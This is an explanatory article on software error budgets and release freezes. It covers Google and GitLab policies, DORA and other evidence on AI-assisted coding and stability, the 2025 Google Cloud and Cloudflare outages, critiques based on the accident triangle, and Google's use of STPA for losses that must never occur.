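Suppose a company sells concert tickets online. Its service receives 1.2 million requests a day, spread evenly at 50,000 an hour, and its objective is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over a rolling window of 28 days. This gives it a budget of 33,600 failed requests. About 360 requests fail on an ordinary day, which uses 30% of the budget over 28 days. The company freezes releases when the budget runs out.

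| Day | What happens | Failures in the last 28 days | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only ordinary failures so far | 10,080 | 70% |
| 10 | A release fails 20% of requests, but engineers stop it after two hours at 5% of traffic | 11,080 | 67% |
| 20 | A release that passed its morning trial fails 10% of all requests for three hours in the evening | 26,080 | 22% |
| 30 | A release that the team rushed through its trial fails 20% of all requests for an hour | 36,080 | −7% |
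| 38 | The failures from day 10 leave the window | 35,080 | −4% |
| 48 | The failures from day 20 leave the window | 20,080 | 40% |
| 49 | A faulty release fails 20% of requests for 90 minutes at 5% of traffic | 20,830 | 38% |
| 58 | The failures from day 30 leave the window | 10,830 | 68% |
| 77 | The failures from day 49 leave the window | 10,080 | 70% |

The freeze lasts 18 days, from day 30 to day 48. If engineers repair the causes of both large failures by day 37, the last 11 days of the freeze are not needed for those repairs. The company could use this time to improve its trials and tests, but if the developers keep writing features instead, they will have more than two weeks of changes waiting when the freeze ends.

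On day 49, they release the first of these changes to 5% of users, and a fault causes 750 failed requests. If they had released the whole backlog to everyone, the same fault would have caused 15,000. That would have overspent the budget again and led to a second freeze lasting until day 58.

A graded policy could have prevented the first freeze. Suppose that on day 20, with 22% of the budget left, the company had started limiting every release to 5% of traffic for its first day. If engineers had caught the next fault after an hour, it would have caused 500 failures instead of 10,000, and the service would have stayed within its budget. This only works for faults that show up in a small trial.

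The outcome also depends on the length of the period. If the budget were reset every 30 days, the company would still overspend on day 30, but the freeze would end the next morning. With a single budget for the 91-day quarter, the same failures would use about 54% of it and there would be no freeze. Choosing the period therefore also determines how often releases will stop, so the people who choose it should agree on it before anyone wants to launch something.

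### What the scheme depends on

People have to decide which errors count, as with the Shakespeare site's refunds. Google calls its monitoring system a "neutral third party", but the measurement is neutral only if developers and operators have agreed on the rules beforehand and someone outside both groups can settle cases the rules don't cover.

Operators also need the authority to stop a launch. Without it, Google says, the objective is just another number in a report. Google wants the product manager, developers and operators all to approve the policy before it takes effect, and treats their approval as a test of the objective. If the operators can't meet the objective without exhausting themselves, or the developers would have to slow down too much, either group can argue for a looser target. If the product manager thinks many users would suffer before the policy required anyone to act,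 the target is too loose.

Alex Bramley, who co-wrote both Google articles on freezes and escalation, told the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that an executive must sign the policy too. Nobody insists on launching a feature after a four-hour outage, but the policy is harder to enforce when a service fails 0.11% of requests and its objective allows 0.10%. Developers can reasonably say that the difference hardly matters, and someone senior has to tell them that the policy applies anyway. Bramley thinks a policy is probably not worth writing if no executive will sign it.

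He also explains why Google blocks releases instead of just asking for more reliability work. When no feature can reach users, there is little point in building more, so a manager will usually assign a few engineers to fix the problem and unblock everyone else. He admits the practice is controversial outside Google.

Some companies allow exceptions for important events, such as a conference where they have promised to show a new feature. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a few "silver bullets", each of which overrides a freeze once. Every use should count as a failure and lead to a review, so that product managers don't rely on them.

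### Loosening the target

A team can also end a freeze by lowering its objective. If the ticket company lowered its target from 99.9% to 99.85% on day 30, its budget would rise to 50,400 failures and it could release again that afternoon, although its customers would be no better off.

Google explicitly allows a team that has trouble launching features to loosen its objective, since an objective is only an estimate of what users need and may be too strict. Google also sees error budgets as useful for showing how a strict target can slow releases.

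Whether a team can justify loosening an objective depends mainly on its users. A table in Google's workbook suggests actions based on whether a service meets its objective, how much manual work it needs and how satisfied its customers are. If the service misses its objective but customers are satisfied, the team should loosen the objective. If it misses its objective and customers are dissatisfied, the team should improve its alerts or fix the product, depending on how much manual work the service needs. If it meets its objective but customers are dissatisfied, the team should tighten the objective. A delayed launch is not a reason to loosen the objective in any of these cases.

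Bramley would look for evidence about users in the same kind of complaints that teams use to check their indicators. If the ticket company had 15,000 failed requests on day 20 and no increase in complaints, its objective may be too strict, or the company may be measuring something that customers don't care about. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, however, because some customers will have bought tickets elsewhere without complaining.

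Bramley recommends reviewing objectives at least once a year, and every one to three months when they are new. A change made at a scheduled review, with the reasons written down, is easier to trust than one requested during a freeze. Bramley also considers a large outage a good occasion for a review, so a change made soon after one isn't always suspicious. A sensible precaution would be to apply the new target only to future periods and let the current freeze run its course. Lowering the target is evasion if the people who want to launch do it themselves, have no evidence about users, and end their own freeze as a result.

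Google's workbook advises those involved to renegotiate the policy if the budget runs out and some of them don't think the policy should apply. This is reasonable if the policy was badly designed, but it also lets anyone who dislikes a freeze reopen the agreement. Bramley's approach, in which an executive enforces the policy as written, protects the agreement better, provided that changes wait for the next review.

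### GitLab's scheme

GitLab, which allows each product team 20 minutes of failure per 28 days, has no automatic release freeze. A team that stays within its 20 minutes only has to understand what used them up. A team that exceeds its allowance must commit to improving reliability and treat new features as secondary. If it does so three months in a row, the issue is added to a management meeting's agenda, and the team may face further restrictions on feature work. These rules apply only to teams that handle more than 0.01% of the site's traffic.

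This response is graded but slow. GitLab reports each team's spending once a month, so a team can exceed its budget for about three months before it faces any restriction beyond its own commitment. The company accepts this delay so that it never has to stop everyone's releases. Its policy also leaves more to negotiation than Thurgood's, because "secondary" doesn't specify how much feature work may continue.

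At GitLab, the infrastructure department sets the error budget in minutes and product managers are responsible for staying within it, so the people with an interest in loosening the target don't set it. A team that wants a temporary exception must explain the problem, show that it has planned the repairs and name a date for reconsidering the exception. A director of product and a senior infrastructure manager, or people above them, must approve it. Teams also can't improve their past results by reassigning a feature to someone else, because the change affects only future failures.

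The grounds for an exception are fairly generous. A team may qualify if its repairs will take longer than a month, if it is still seeking funding for them, or if an important business goal comes first and the site's reliability is not directly affected. In late June 2026, the handbook listed one exception, for a team working on the site's long-term growth. The team's target was 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure instead of 20. The exception was due for review on 30 April 2026, or earlier if the team's share of traffic exceeded 5%, but two months later it was still listed with no new review date.

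GitLab has also changed what counts as a failure. It raised the limit on how long a request may take to five seconds, because the earlier limit didn't suit every kind of request, and later let teams choose their own limits for individual functions. Such changes can be reasonable, since creating a large report takes longer than opening a page. But they affect the budget the same way a lower target does, and a team could use them to get back within its 20-minute budget without changing its official objective of 99.95%.

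## Evidence that error budgets change what teams do

The case for halting releases when an error budget runs out depends on three claims: that changes cause outages, that releasing faster makes a service less stable, and that teams with error budgets balance speed and stability better than teams without them. Google has published an estimate for the first. Survey results on the second are mixed, and the evidence for the third is mostly the experience of people who have tried error budgets.

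### How many outages a freeze could prevent

Thurgood cites Google's estimate that changes cause roughly 70% of its outages, without explaining how Google counted or over what period. Counting takes judgement, because an outage often has several causes. Google's June 2025 outage, for example, required both faulty code and a later policy change, and an investigator could reasonably blame either one.

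A team also can't use the 70% figure to work out how risky a typical change is, because that depends on how many changes did no harm. Suppose a service has ten outages a year and changes cause seven of them. If the team makes 100 changes a year, 7% of them cause an outage, but if it makes 10,000, 0.07% do. A four-week freeze would avoid about half an outage on average in both cases, but it would hold back about eight changes in the first case and nearly 770 in the second. Some of the outages avoided during the freeze would happen later, when the delayed changes went out.

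DORA, a research programme that Google has owned since 2018, asked people who build software what share of their changes made the service worse and needed a fix. In its report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the median answer was between 8% and 16%, and 38% of respondents gave a higher figure. Most changes therefore seem to be harmless, even in teams with a fairly poor record. These are respondents' own estimates, and many of the failures they counted were probably too small to count as outages at Google, so the survey's figures can't be combined with Google's outage figure.

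Even if changes cause 70% of outages, a freeze may not reduce the total. Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, accepts that every change carries some risk but argues that slowing down after an outage makes further failures more likely. One possible reason is the backlog that builds up during a freeze.

### Whether faster teams are less stable

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) surveyed software teams every year for more than a decade, and according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), its reports became a key reference for the industry. The 2025 edition draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses, collected between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative research.

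DORA measures speed, which it calls throughput, by how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to problems users have noticed.

DORA is best known for finding that fast teams are often also stable, and it calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". In 2025, it sorted respondents into seven groups by their answers about performance, working conditions and well-being. Two groups, together 40% of respondents, did well on both speed and stability. Another 15% worked on stable systems but released slowly, and 10% did badly on both. DORA cites another group, with 7% of respondents, as a warning about speed without stability, but it also describes those teams as releasing slowly.

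The survey shows that speed and stability can go together, but it compares different teams at a single moment. Good automated tests can help a team both release often and break little, so a team without them couldn't necessarily double its pace and stay as stable. Still, the finding suggests that slow releases aren't what makes a service reliable. If so, a release freeze helps mainly through the repairs and tests that engineers complete during it, and a team that spends the freeze writing features gains little.

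### What AI-assisted coding has changed

AI coding tools offer a partial test, because they let teams produce changes faster without necessarily improving how teams check those changes. DORA's 2024 survey found that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In the 2025 survey, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, greater adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability.

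To estimate these effects, DORA gave each respondent a score for how much they relied on AI, how far they trusted its output and how readily they turned to it. It then compared people with different scores but similar traits and working environments. This method can't establish causation, since people on unstable projects may use AI more. DORA also checked whether AI makes instability less harmful, for example because teams can repair faults faster, but found no sign of it, as unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout.

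Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to teams making more changes without strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

These results are already dated, because in mid-2025 61% of respondents had never used AI as an agent that changes code largely unsupervised. There will be no 2026 edition to update them, according to Circei's *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026). Circei, who runs a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that DORA is turning to interviews and observation because an annual survey is too slow. DORA did publish a report in 2026 on the financial return from AI coding. In it, DORA tells companies to expect a temporary fall in productivity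 and stability after they adopt AI, partly because testing and approval can't keep up with the amount of new code, according to @IT's *生成AIは失敗だった?* (2026).

More recent evidence comes from the records of a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

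Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Part of the rise was company-wide. By comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of co-workers in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46.

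Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1 times in number while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Even so, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

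An error budget depends on the total number of failures, so a team that makes more changes can use more of its budget even if the rate of bad changes stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that the number of changes each developer undid rose by a factor of 1.4, while their total output rose by a factor of 1.8. Suppose bad releases used to use 25% of a service's monthly budget. If the service receives 3.1 times as many changes and each is as risky as before, bad releases will use about 78%, and ordinary errors could use up the rest. To release three times as much within the same budget, the team has to make each change about a third as harmful.

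He and colleagues did not measure outages, so nobody can tell whether this company would have overspent an error budget. They warn that counts of reverted changes miss many defects and incidents, and that AI-labelled changes may have been safer to begin with. The company did not limit AI spending and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

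### Whether budgets improve the balance

No published study appears to have compared teams that have error budgets with similar teams that don't. There also seem to be no reliable figures for how many organisations have an error budget, or how many of those halt releases when it runs out. Google has described its rules in detail but has not published a comparison of its services before and after adopting them. GitLab's scheme is unusually well documented, but it has no automatic release freeze, so it can't be used to judge whether freezes work.

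A before-and-after comparison would be misleading because teams freeze releases after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better whatever they do. A freeze may also only postpone some failures. A fairer study would introduce the policy to different teams at different times, compare each with teams that had not yet started, and follow them for several quarters after any freeze. A study of AI tools by He and colleagues used much the same design. Companies that use error budgets already keep the records such a study would need.

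So far, the evidence comes from practitioners, and they disagree even within one company. In *SLOs are not just about error budgets*, Goutham Veeramachaneni describes his time on call at Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software. The team's old alerts went off when more than 1% of requests had failed, or responses had been slow, for 15 minutes. If everything went down on a weekend, it could take half an hour for an engineer to be alerted and reach a laptop. On quiet days, one user opening a complicated dashboard could set off an alert, even though the service ended the month well within its target.

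Before the team based its alerts on service level objectives, one alert went off every few days, and sometimes several times a day. Afterward it went off once every few weeks, and when it did, there was a real problem to solve. Other teams quickly copied the alerting rules.

Veeramachaneni says he never wondered how much of the month's budget was left. His team would not have slowed its releases if an incident on the first day had used 95% of the budget, but it would have after three outages in a week. This is a reasonable way to judge risk, since a single fault that engineers have already fixed may be a poor guide to the rest of the month. But he would leave the decision to the instincts of a manager and a senior engineer, which brings back the negotiation that the budget was supposed to end.

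He also thinks the freeze rule discourages adoption. Teams avoid committing to a target because they fear what will happen if they spend the budget early. At Grafana Labs, missing a target had few consequences, so teams were willing to start with a default and correct it later. Brian Singer, who co-founded Hidalgo's company, Nobl9, says in Google's podcast that some potential customers give up on objectives altogether because they decide they can't enforce an error budget.

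When Veeramachaneni showed his post to department heads at Grafana Labs, several objected that they do delay releases when a public service has nearly exhausted its budget, because breaching the contract with customers would cost money. The managers responsible for the contracts acted on the budget even though the engineer on call had no use for it. This suggests that companies are more likely to enforce a budget when exceeding it costs them money, though the evidence here comes from only one company.

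Singer and his colleague Hidalgo report other kinds of benefits. At one Nobl9 customer, a service lost a little of its error budget whenever certain programs restarted, but never enough to justify an investigation. When the losses became more frequent, engineers investigated and found an underlying fault. Hidalgo found objectives most useful in weekly meetings, where a team could scan a few graphs and assign someone to investigate an odd one. Singer says companies that report error budgets to executives find it easier to defend spending on reliability. He has also seen adoption fail, typically when someone outside a team wrote its objectives and the team treated them as paperwork.

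Both men have a commercial interest in these stories. The benefits they describe, finding faults and persuading managers, are good reasons to measure a budget, but they don't show that teams with budgets release more safely.

### Two outages and the halts that followed

Two large outages in 2025 offer some evidence of how companies decide to stop making changes. The first hit Google Cloud on 12 June. According to Google's incident report, engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty part of the quota-checking program everywhere within about 40 minutes. But in one large American region, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer to recover.

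The second was on 18 November at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's report traces it to a change in database permissions that caused duplicate entries in a file read by its bot-detection software. The file grew too large for the software to accept, and the software crashed on machines across the network. Traffic was largely back to normal after 3 hours and 10 minutes, and all systems were after 5 hours and 46 minutes.

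Dividing the length of each outage by the 52.6 minutes a year that a 99.99% target allows gives:

| Outage | Length | Years of a 99.99% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, worst-affected region | 2 h 40 min | 3.0 |
| Google Cloud, until the last products recovered | More than 7 h | More than 8 |
| Cloudflare, main traffic | 3 h 10 min | 3.6 |
| Cloudflare, until all systems recovered | 5 h 46 min | 6.6 |

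These figures are upper limits, because they treat every request as failing throughout, which was not the case in either outage.

After recovering, Google froze all changes to the quota-checking system that had failed, along with manual changes to the policies it reads, until engineers had made the system safe. The freeze did not cover the whole of Google Cloud. The report includes no mention of an error budget or of who made the decision.

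Cloudflare's November report lists planned repairs but no general halt to changes. On 5 December, a second outage affected about 28% of the company's web traffic for some 25 minutes. Dane Knecht, its chief technology officer, then announced that the company was stopping all changes to its network until it had better ways of limiting and undoing them. He did not cite an error budget either.

Weighted by traffic, the December outage was equivalent to about seven minutes of total downtime, or 13% of a year's error budget at a 99.99% target. The November outage was far larger, but the December one led to the general halt. Cloudflare seems to have reacted to two serious failures in less than three weeks, much as Veeramachaneni's team would have slowed down after three outages in a week.

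With a 99.99% objective, Thurgood's policy would have halted Cloudflare's releases on 18 November, and the freeze would still have been in force on 5 December. But the freeze might not have prevented the second outage, because the policy exempts security fixes and Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites.

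## Large and unacceptable failures in software services

An error budget adds failures together, which makes sense only if they do roughly the same harm. Google's book on SRE describes two faults in a contact management application that do unequal harm. One stops some profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Engineers would want to fix the pictures quickly. For the second fault, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while they find the cause and clean up, because exposing private data could destroy users' trust.

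Suppose the application receives a million requests a day and has an objective of 99.9% over 28 days, which gives it a budget of 28,000 failures. A fault that affects 280 requests uses 1% of the budget, whether users see a blank square or a stranger's phone numbers. The privacy fault may use even less, because a server that promptly sends the wrong contacts still returns a success code, and a simple indicator would count those requests as good. If the team then takes the service down for an hour to stop the leak, about 41,700 requests fail. That is 149% of the budget and would lead to a release freeze, even though taking the service down was the correct response.

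The team could create a separate indicator for privacy, as many teams do for speed. It would then have to decide how many people's contacts it would tolerate exposing to strangers.

### Hochstein's objection

In 2021 Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who has worked at Netflix and Airbnb, made a broader objection that also covers ordinary outages. His post *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*, on his blog Surfing Complexity, starts from the premise that large incidents do an organisation much more harm than small ones, so it should work on reducing the risk of large ones. But teams mostly learn about small incidents from error budgets, because those happen most often. Near misses don't affect the budget, and a major incident overwhelms it only after the damage is done. A team that fixes the causes of small incidents also won't necessarily have fewer large ones. If all this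 is right, a service can stay within its budget for years without reducing its risk of a large incident.

Hochstein gives no figures for the cost of large incidents, but figures exist for workplace accidents. *Determining risk potential through accidents and near-accidents*, a study of a steel factory, reports that fatal and permanently disabling accidents make up only 1% of all occupational accidents but more than half of accident costs in many industries. Software may be different, but the premise is plausible. For example, Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 may have used several years of the error budget for a 99.99% target in one day.

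His point about what budgets measure applies to Google's mobile game, where bad releases use more of the error budget over time than a rare server failure does. Fixing releases first is correct if every failed request does the same harm. But if players who can't log in for 20 hours leave for good, the server failure may be the bigger problem, and the company couldn't learn this from its budget.

Hochstein also thinks that developers who run their own software don't need a budget to find recurring problems, because they get woken up when it fails. He accepts that budgets may help where developers and operators are separate groups, or where developers have little say over their own work.

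### The accident triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and studied thousands of workplace accident claims in the 1920s. According to Hochstein, Heinrich reported in a 1931 book that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People came to call this ratio the accident triangle. Heinrich advised preventing the accidents and letting the injuries "take care of themselves".

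The ratio alone doesn't justify that advice. Suppose that in one year a building site has 29 minor injuries (25 cut hands and four falls) and one major injury, also a fall. If better gloves prevent 20 of the cuts, minor injuries drop by 69%, but the risk of a major injury doesn't change, and the ratio is now 1:9. Heinrich's advice works only if minor and major injuries have the same causes, or if measures that reduce the causes of one also happen to reduce the causes of the other.

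Hochstein cites several studies against Heinrich, which he takes from a textbook by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. In the airline study, *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), published in a Flight Safety Foundation journal, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American jet carriers' rates of non-fatal events with a passenger's risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight. Between January 1990 and March 1996, the correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Carriers with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. Similarly, between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major domestic carriers, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

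These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because fatal crashes are so rare that a carrier's death rate depends largely on luck. America's long-established national carriers had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths in the ten years to 1996. USAir's risk per flight in that decade was five times that of the others combined, but in the previous decade it had been about five times lower. Barnett and Wang calculate that even if all the carriers were equally safe, there would be an 11% chance of one doing as badly as USAir. Death rates this noisy could easily hide a real connection. With ten carriers, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test.

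Barnett and Wang conclude only that non-fatal events don't help measure how safe a carrier currently is. They also write that safety staff must learn what they can from every incident to prevent similar ones, which is close to the opposite of ignoring small failures.

The Finnish evidence is somewhat better. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that fatal and non-fatal accident rates in construction moved in opposite directions between 1977 and 1991, by more than chance would explain, with deaths becoming more frequent when less building was under way. They take this to support the view that different types of accident have different causes, but warn that the non-fatal count depends partly on how people define and record accidents. *Rakennusalan tyoturvallisuuden kehitys* (2023), a later Finnish study of construction safety, similarly found that small accidents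 became more frequent as the industry expanded, while severe ones did not. It also found that younger workers and agency workers were more prone to accidents, so a boom that brings in new people could raise the rate of small accidents without raising the rate of severe ones. Both studies describe a national industry, however, and a single company's small accidents might still be a useful warning.

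Hochstein's most famous example is Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 after what he describes as six years without injuries or incidents. NASA's *February Is For Remembrance* gives a narrower record, saying that company executives had flown to the rig that day to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work). NASA suggests that the disaster might not have happened if the companies had paid attention to process safety, which here means keeping oil and gas under control, as well as workplace safety. A crew can be good at avoiding falls and crushed fingers without being any better at preventing a blowout.

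Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that investigators found nobody had told the Deepwater Horizon crew what was learned from similar near misses on other rigs. Those near misses were relevant warnings and resembled the disaster far more closely than any injury on board, but the injury count did not include them.

### Small failures that share a cause with large ones

Hochstein may be right that small failures in general are a poor guide to large ones, but the near misses on other rigs suggest that some have the same causes. They also suggest that a team reduces its risk by fixing those causes, though it is hard to recognise which small failures share them.

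One way to assess a small failure is to ask what kept it small. A fault in a single user's connection can't spread to anyone else, so fixing it doesn't help prevent large outages. If engineers catch a faulty release at 5% of traffic, the failure would have been 20 times as large had they sent the release to everyone. The trial worked as a safeguard, but the team should find out why its tests missed the fault and make sure that no release can skip the trial. Sometimes only luck kept a failure small, for example because a configuration error happened to reach a region at three in the morning. These failures deserve the most attention, even though they may use hardly any of the budget.

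A team can also study large outages, its own or other companies', list the safeguards that were missing, and check whether the same gaps appear in its small incidents. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, for example, showed that the company needed better ways to limit and undo changes. A team that finds this gap in a 25-minute incident learns something about its risk of a six-hour one.

A team can't settle the question statistically for a single service. Suppose the service has one large outage every five years on average, and the team halves this risk by fixing the causes of small failures. The chance of going five years without a large outage rises from 37% to 61%, so the team couldn't tell from five such years whether its work had helped. Hochstein similarly argues in *The demon of the gaps* that incidents are too few and too variable for anyone to estimate the effect of reliability work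 with useful precision. This also counts against his own claim that error budgets don't reduce the risk of large incidents. His evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a team with plenty of budget left has no reason to think a large outage is unlikely.

Hochstein would rather follow up what he calls signals, such as a near miss that no user noticed or an odd remark in a chat channel. He told the StaffEng Podcast that at Netflix he tried to get colleagues to write about near misses as well as big incidents, in a project called Oops. This approach needs experienced engineers with time to investigate, and managers can't use it to compare one month with the next. A company could still use it alongside an error budget, because the two inform different decisions.

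He has since conjectured, in InfoQ's *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, that once a system is reliable enough, its large failures start either when someone tries to deal with a smaller incident or when software meant to improve reliability interacts unexpectedly with the rest of the system. Cloudflare's December outage loosely fits this conjecture, since engineers caused it while protecting customers from a security flaw. But big systems contain so much protective software that some of it would probably be involved in most large outages anyway.

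If the conjecture is true, it weakens his earlier argument. Fewer small incidents would mean fewer hurried repairs, and so fewer chances for a repair to go badly wrong. But teams often prevent small incidents by adding protective software, which creates new ways to fail.

### Google's "error budgets of zero"

Treynor Sloss, who started SRE at Google, now also thinks that error budgets are not enough. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), a USENIX article, he and his colleague Tim Falzone write that error budgets worked well when Google's products were largely "stateless" web services, which keep no data from one request to the next. A failed request to such a service does no lasting damage, and the user can try again. Google's products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses that must never occur. Falzone and Treynor Sloss name privacy breaches, data loss and breaches of regulation,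 and say that making these rare and repairing them quickly is not good enough.

This goes well beyond pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, the exceptions that Treynor Sloss named in 2016, although the contact-list example appeared in the same book. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, says in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that Treynor Sloss recruited him by asking how Google could keep the balance between reliability and innovation without the losses that an error budget permits. But Google hasn't abandoned error budgets. Its web page on the new approach still lists them among the methods that keep failures rare, and describes the company as "exploring" the alternative.

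The alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. Leveson explains an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works, whereas engineers usually explain it as a chain of events in which some part broke.

In *Constraints and Controls*, Nolan (2020) retells one of Leveson's examples. During an exercise, a fighter pilot aimed at another aircraft, selected a dummy missile and fired, but the plane launched a live one. An antenna was blocking the dummy missile's tube, and the plane's software was designed to substitute another missile when the chosen tube was blocked. The pilot, the software and the missile all did what they were supposed to do, so stricter reliability targets for each one would not have helped.

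In STAMP, whatever controls a process needs a goal, a way of acting on the process, a model of how the process works, and feedback about its current state. For example, a thermostat with no faults can still leave people cold if it reads the temperature of the wrong room.

Engineers apply these ideas to a particular system using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They begin with the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazard states, conditions of the whole system that lead to a loss if circumstances turn out badly. Next they draw a diagram of what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every action a controller can take, they ask when it would be unsafe. STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action.

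Theo Klein, an engineer who works on Google Maps, describes using STPA on a planned program that would mark closed roads on the map. The loss to prevent was sending drivers into a street with a parade. Klein's team found a case of the first type below, and the other three examples are hypothetical:

| Unsafe control action | Example with a parade |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The program never adds the closure |
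| It takes a wrong or inadequate action | It closes the next street instead |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It adds the closure an hour after the parade starts |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It removes the closure halfway through the parade |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The planned program would receive a file of all current closures, compare it with the previous file and add any new closures to the map. If it failed to add the parade closure, because of a network error for instance, the next comparison would find that closure in both files, and the program would not try to add it again. Its designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map.

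Five engineers spent a total of 27 hours on the analysis, including fixing the seven design flaws they found. The fixes took little effort because nobody had written the program yet and the team only had to change the design document.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems with STPA, taking a few engineer-weeks each, and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. They don't estimate how many of these would have happened, or how many an ordinary design review would have caught. Their results show that STPA finds flaws, but not that it prevents more losses than other methods would for the same effort.

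### The 2021 quota incident

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate hazard states with a 2021 Google outage. Google sets quotas on how much computing capacity some of its internal services may use. When a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the quota rightsizer lowers the quota so that the capacity doesn't sit idle. Lowering a quota below what the service needed would be an unsafe control action of the second type, because the service would run short of capacity.

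In 2021, the rightsizer received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's actual usage. Google's systems delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the quota was wrong. But no one had set up notifications for pending cuts, so nobody intervened. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

For those weeks the service was in a hazard state, but it still had all the capacity it needed. Unless something else was wrong, its requests succeeded at the normal rate, so its burn rate gave no warning and an error budget policy would have let its developers keep releasing until the cut. An alert on the pending cut would have given engineers weeks to respond, rather than the minutes they would have had after an alert on failed requests.

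Google's engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but paid less attention to the complicated process that measured usage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA leads quickly to this weakness because it examines feedback as well as actions, and that Google often finds feedback is less well understood. Their account is retrospective, so the flaw may look easier to find than it was. Still, it would have been hard to identify the repairs they describe from an error budget. Engineers redesigned other parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer, rather than giving it a stricter objective.

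Google had a very similar failure in December 2020, when Gmail, YouTube and other services went down. In *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*, Bergen and Grant (2020) traced it to a migration that had begun in October. According to Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, parts of an old quota system reported zero usage for the service that identifies users. When a grace period expired, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google's safety checks against unintended quota changes didn't cover a reading of zero. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't name the service in their story, so it could be the same outage with a different date. If they were separate outages, Google had the same kind of failure twice within about a year.

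### What zero means

An error budget of zero can't work like other error budgets. Calculating its burn rate would mean dividing by zero, and a team that starts with no budget could never release anything. Falzone and Treynor Sloss must therefore mean something other than a very strict objective.

They can't mean that such losses will never happen either. Their list includes data loss, yet cloud storage providers publish durability targets, which give the share of stored objects that should survive a year. With a target of eleven nines, or 99.999999999%, a customer with ten million objects would expect to lose one every 10,000 years, which is practically never. But a provider that stores 100 trillion objects would expect to lose 1,000 every year. Even this assumes that the provider has correctly estimated how often copies fail together, and a faulty program that deletes every copy at once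 could make the target irrelevant.

Providers also choose how much durability to pay for. Google counts the extra storage that protects data against loss as a cost of reliability. A company could always pay to store one more copy, so at some point it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Klein says STPA involves the same kind of decision. Every loss on the list is unacceptable by definition, but his team still has to choose which scenarios to fix first. It considers how many ways a scenario can come about and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. If 20% of the cost would remove 80% of the problems, the team starts "horse trading". Snover says people who use the MIT approach have to deal with every scenario, because they design things like nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, but that this doesn't work for commercial software. Google's engineers typically do only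 about a fifth of an analysis, because they find so much to fix in that part.

Zero therefore makes more sense as a design constraint than as a forecast, meaning that no one may plan for such a loss or trade it against a new feature. Engineers can turn the aim of not losing users' data into a requirement they can check. Nolan's example is keeping at least three copies of all critical data. A program can verify every few minutes that three copies exist, whereas nobody can verify that data will never be lost. Losing one copy goes unnoticed by users and uses none of the error budget, but it violates the constraint, so engineers have to restore the copy before the others fail.

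For the contact application, missing pictures could still count against the ordinary budget of 28,000 failures. To prevent the application from showing a user someone else's contacts, the team would set a constraint, for example that the server must check who owns a contact list each time it sends one. Any design that skips the check would be a defect, however rarely it caused harm. A single confirmed leak would justify taking the service down, and the team would not have to count that downtime against its releases.

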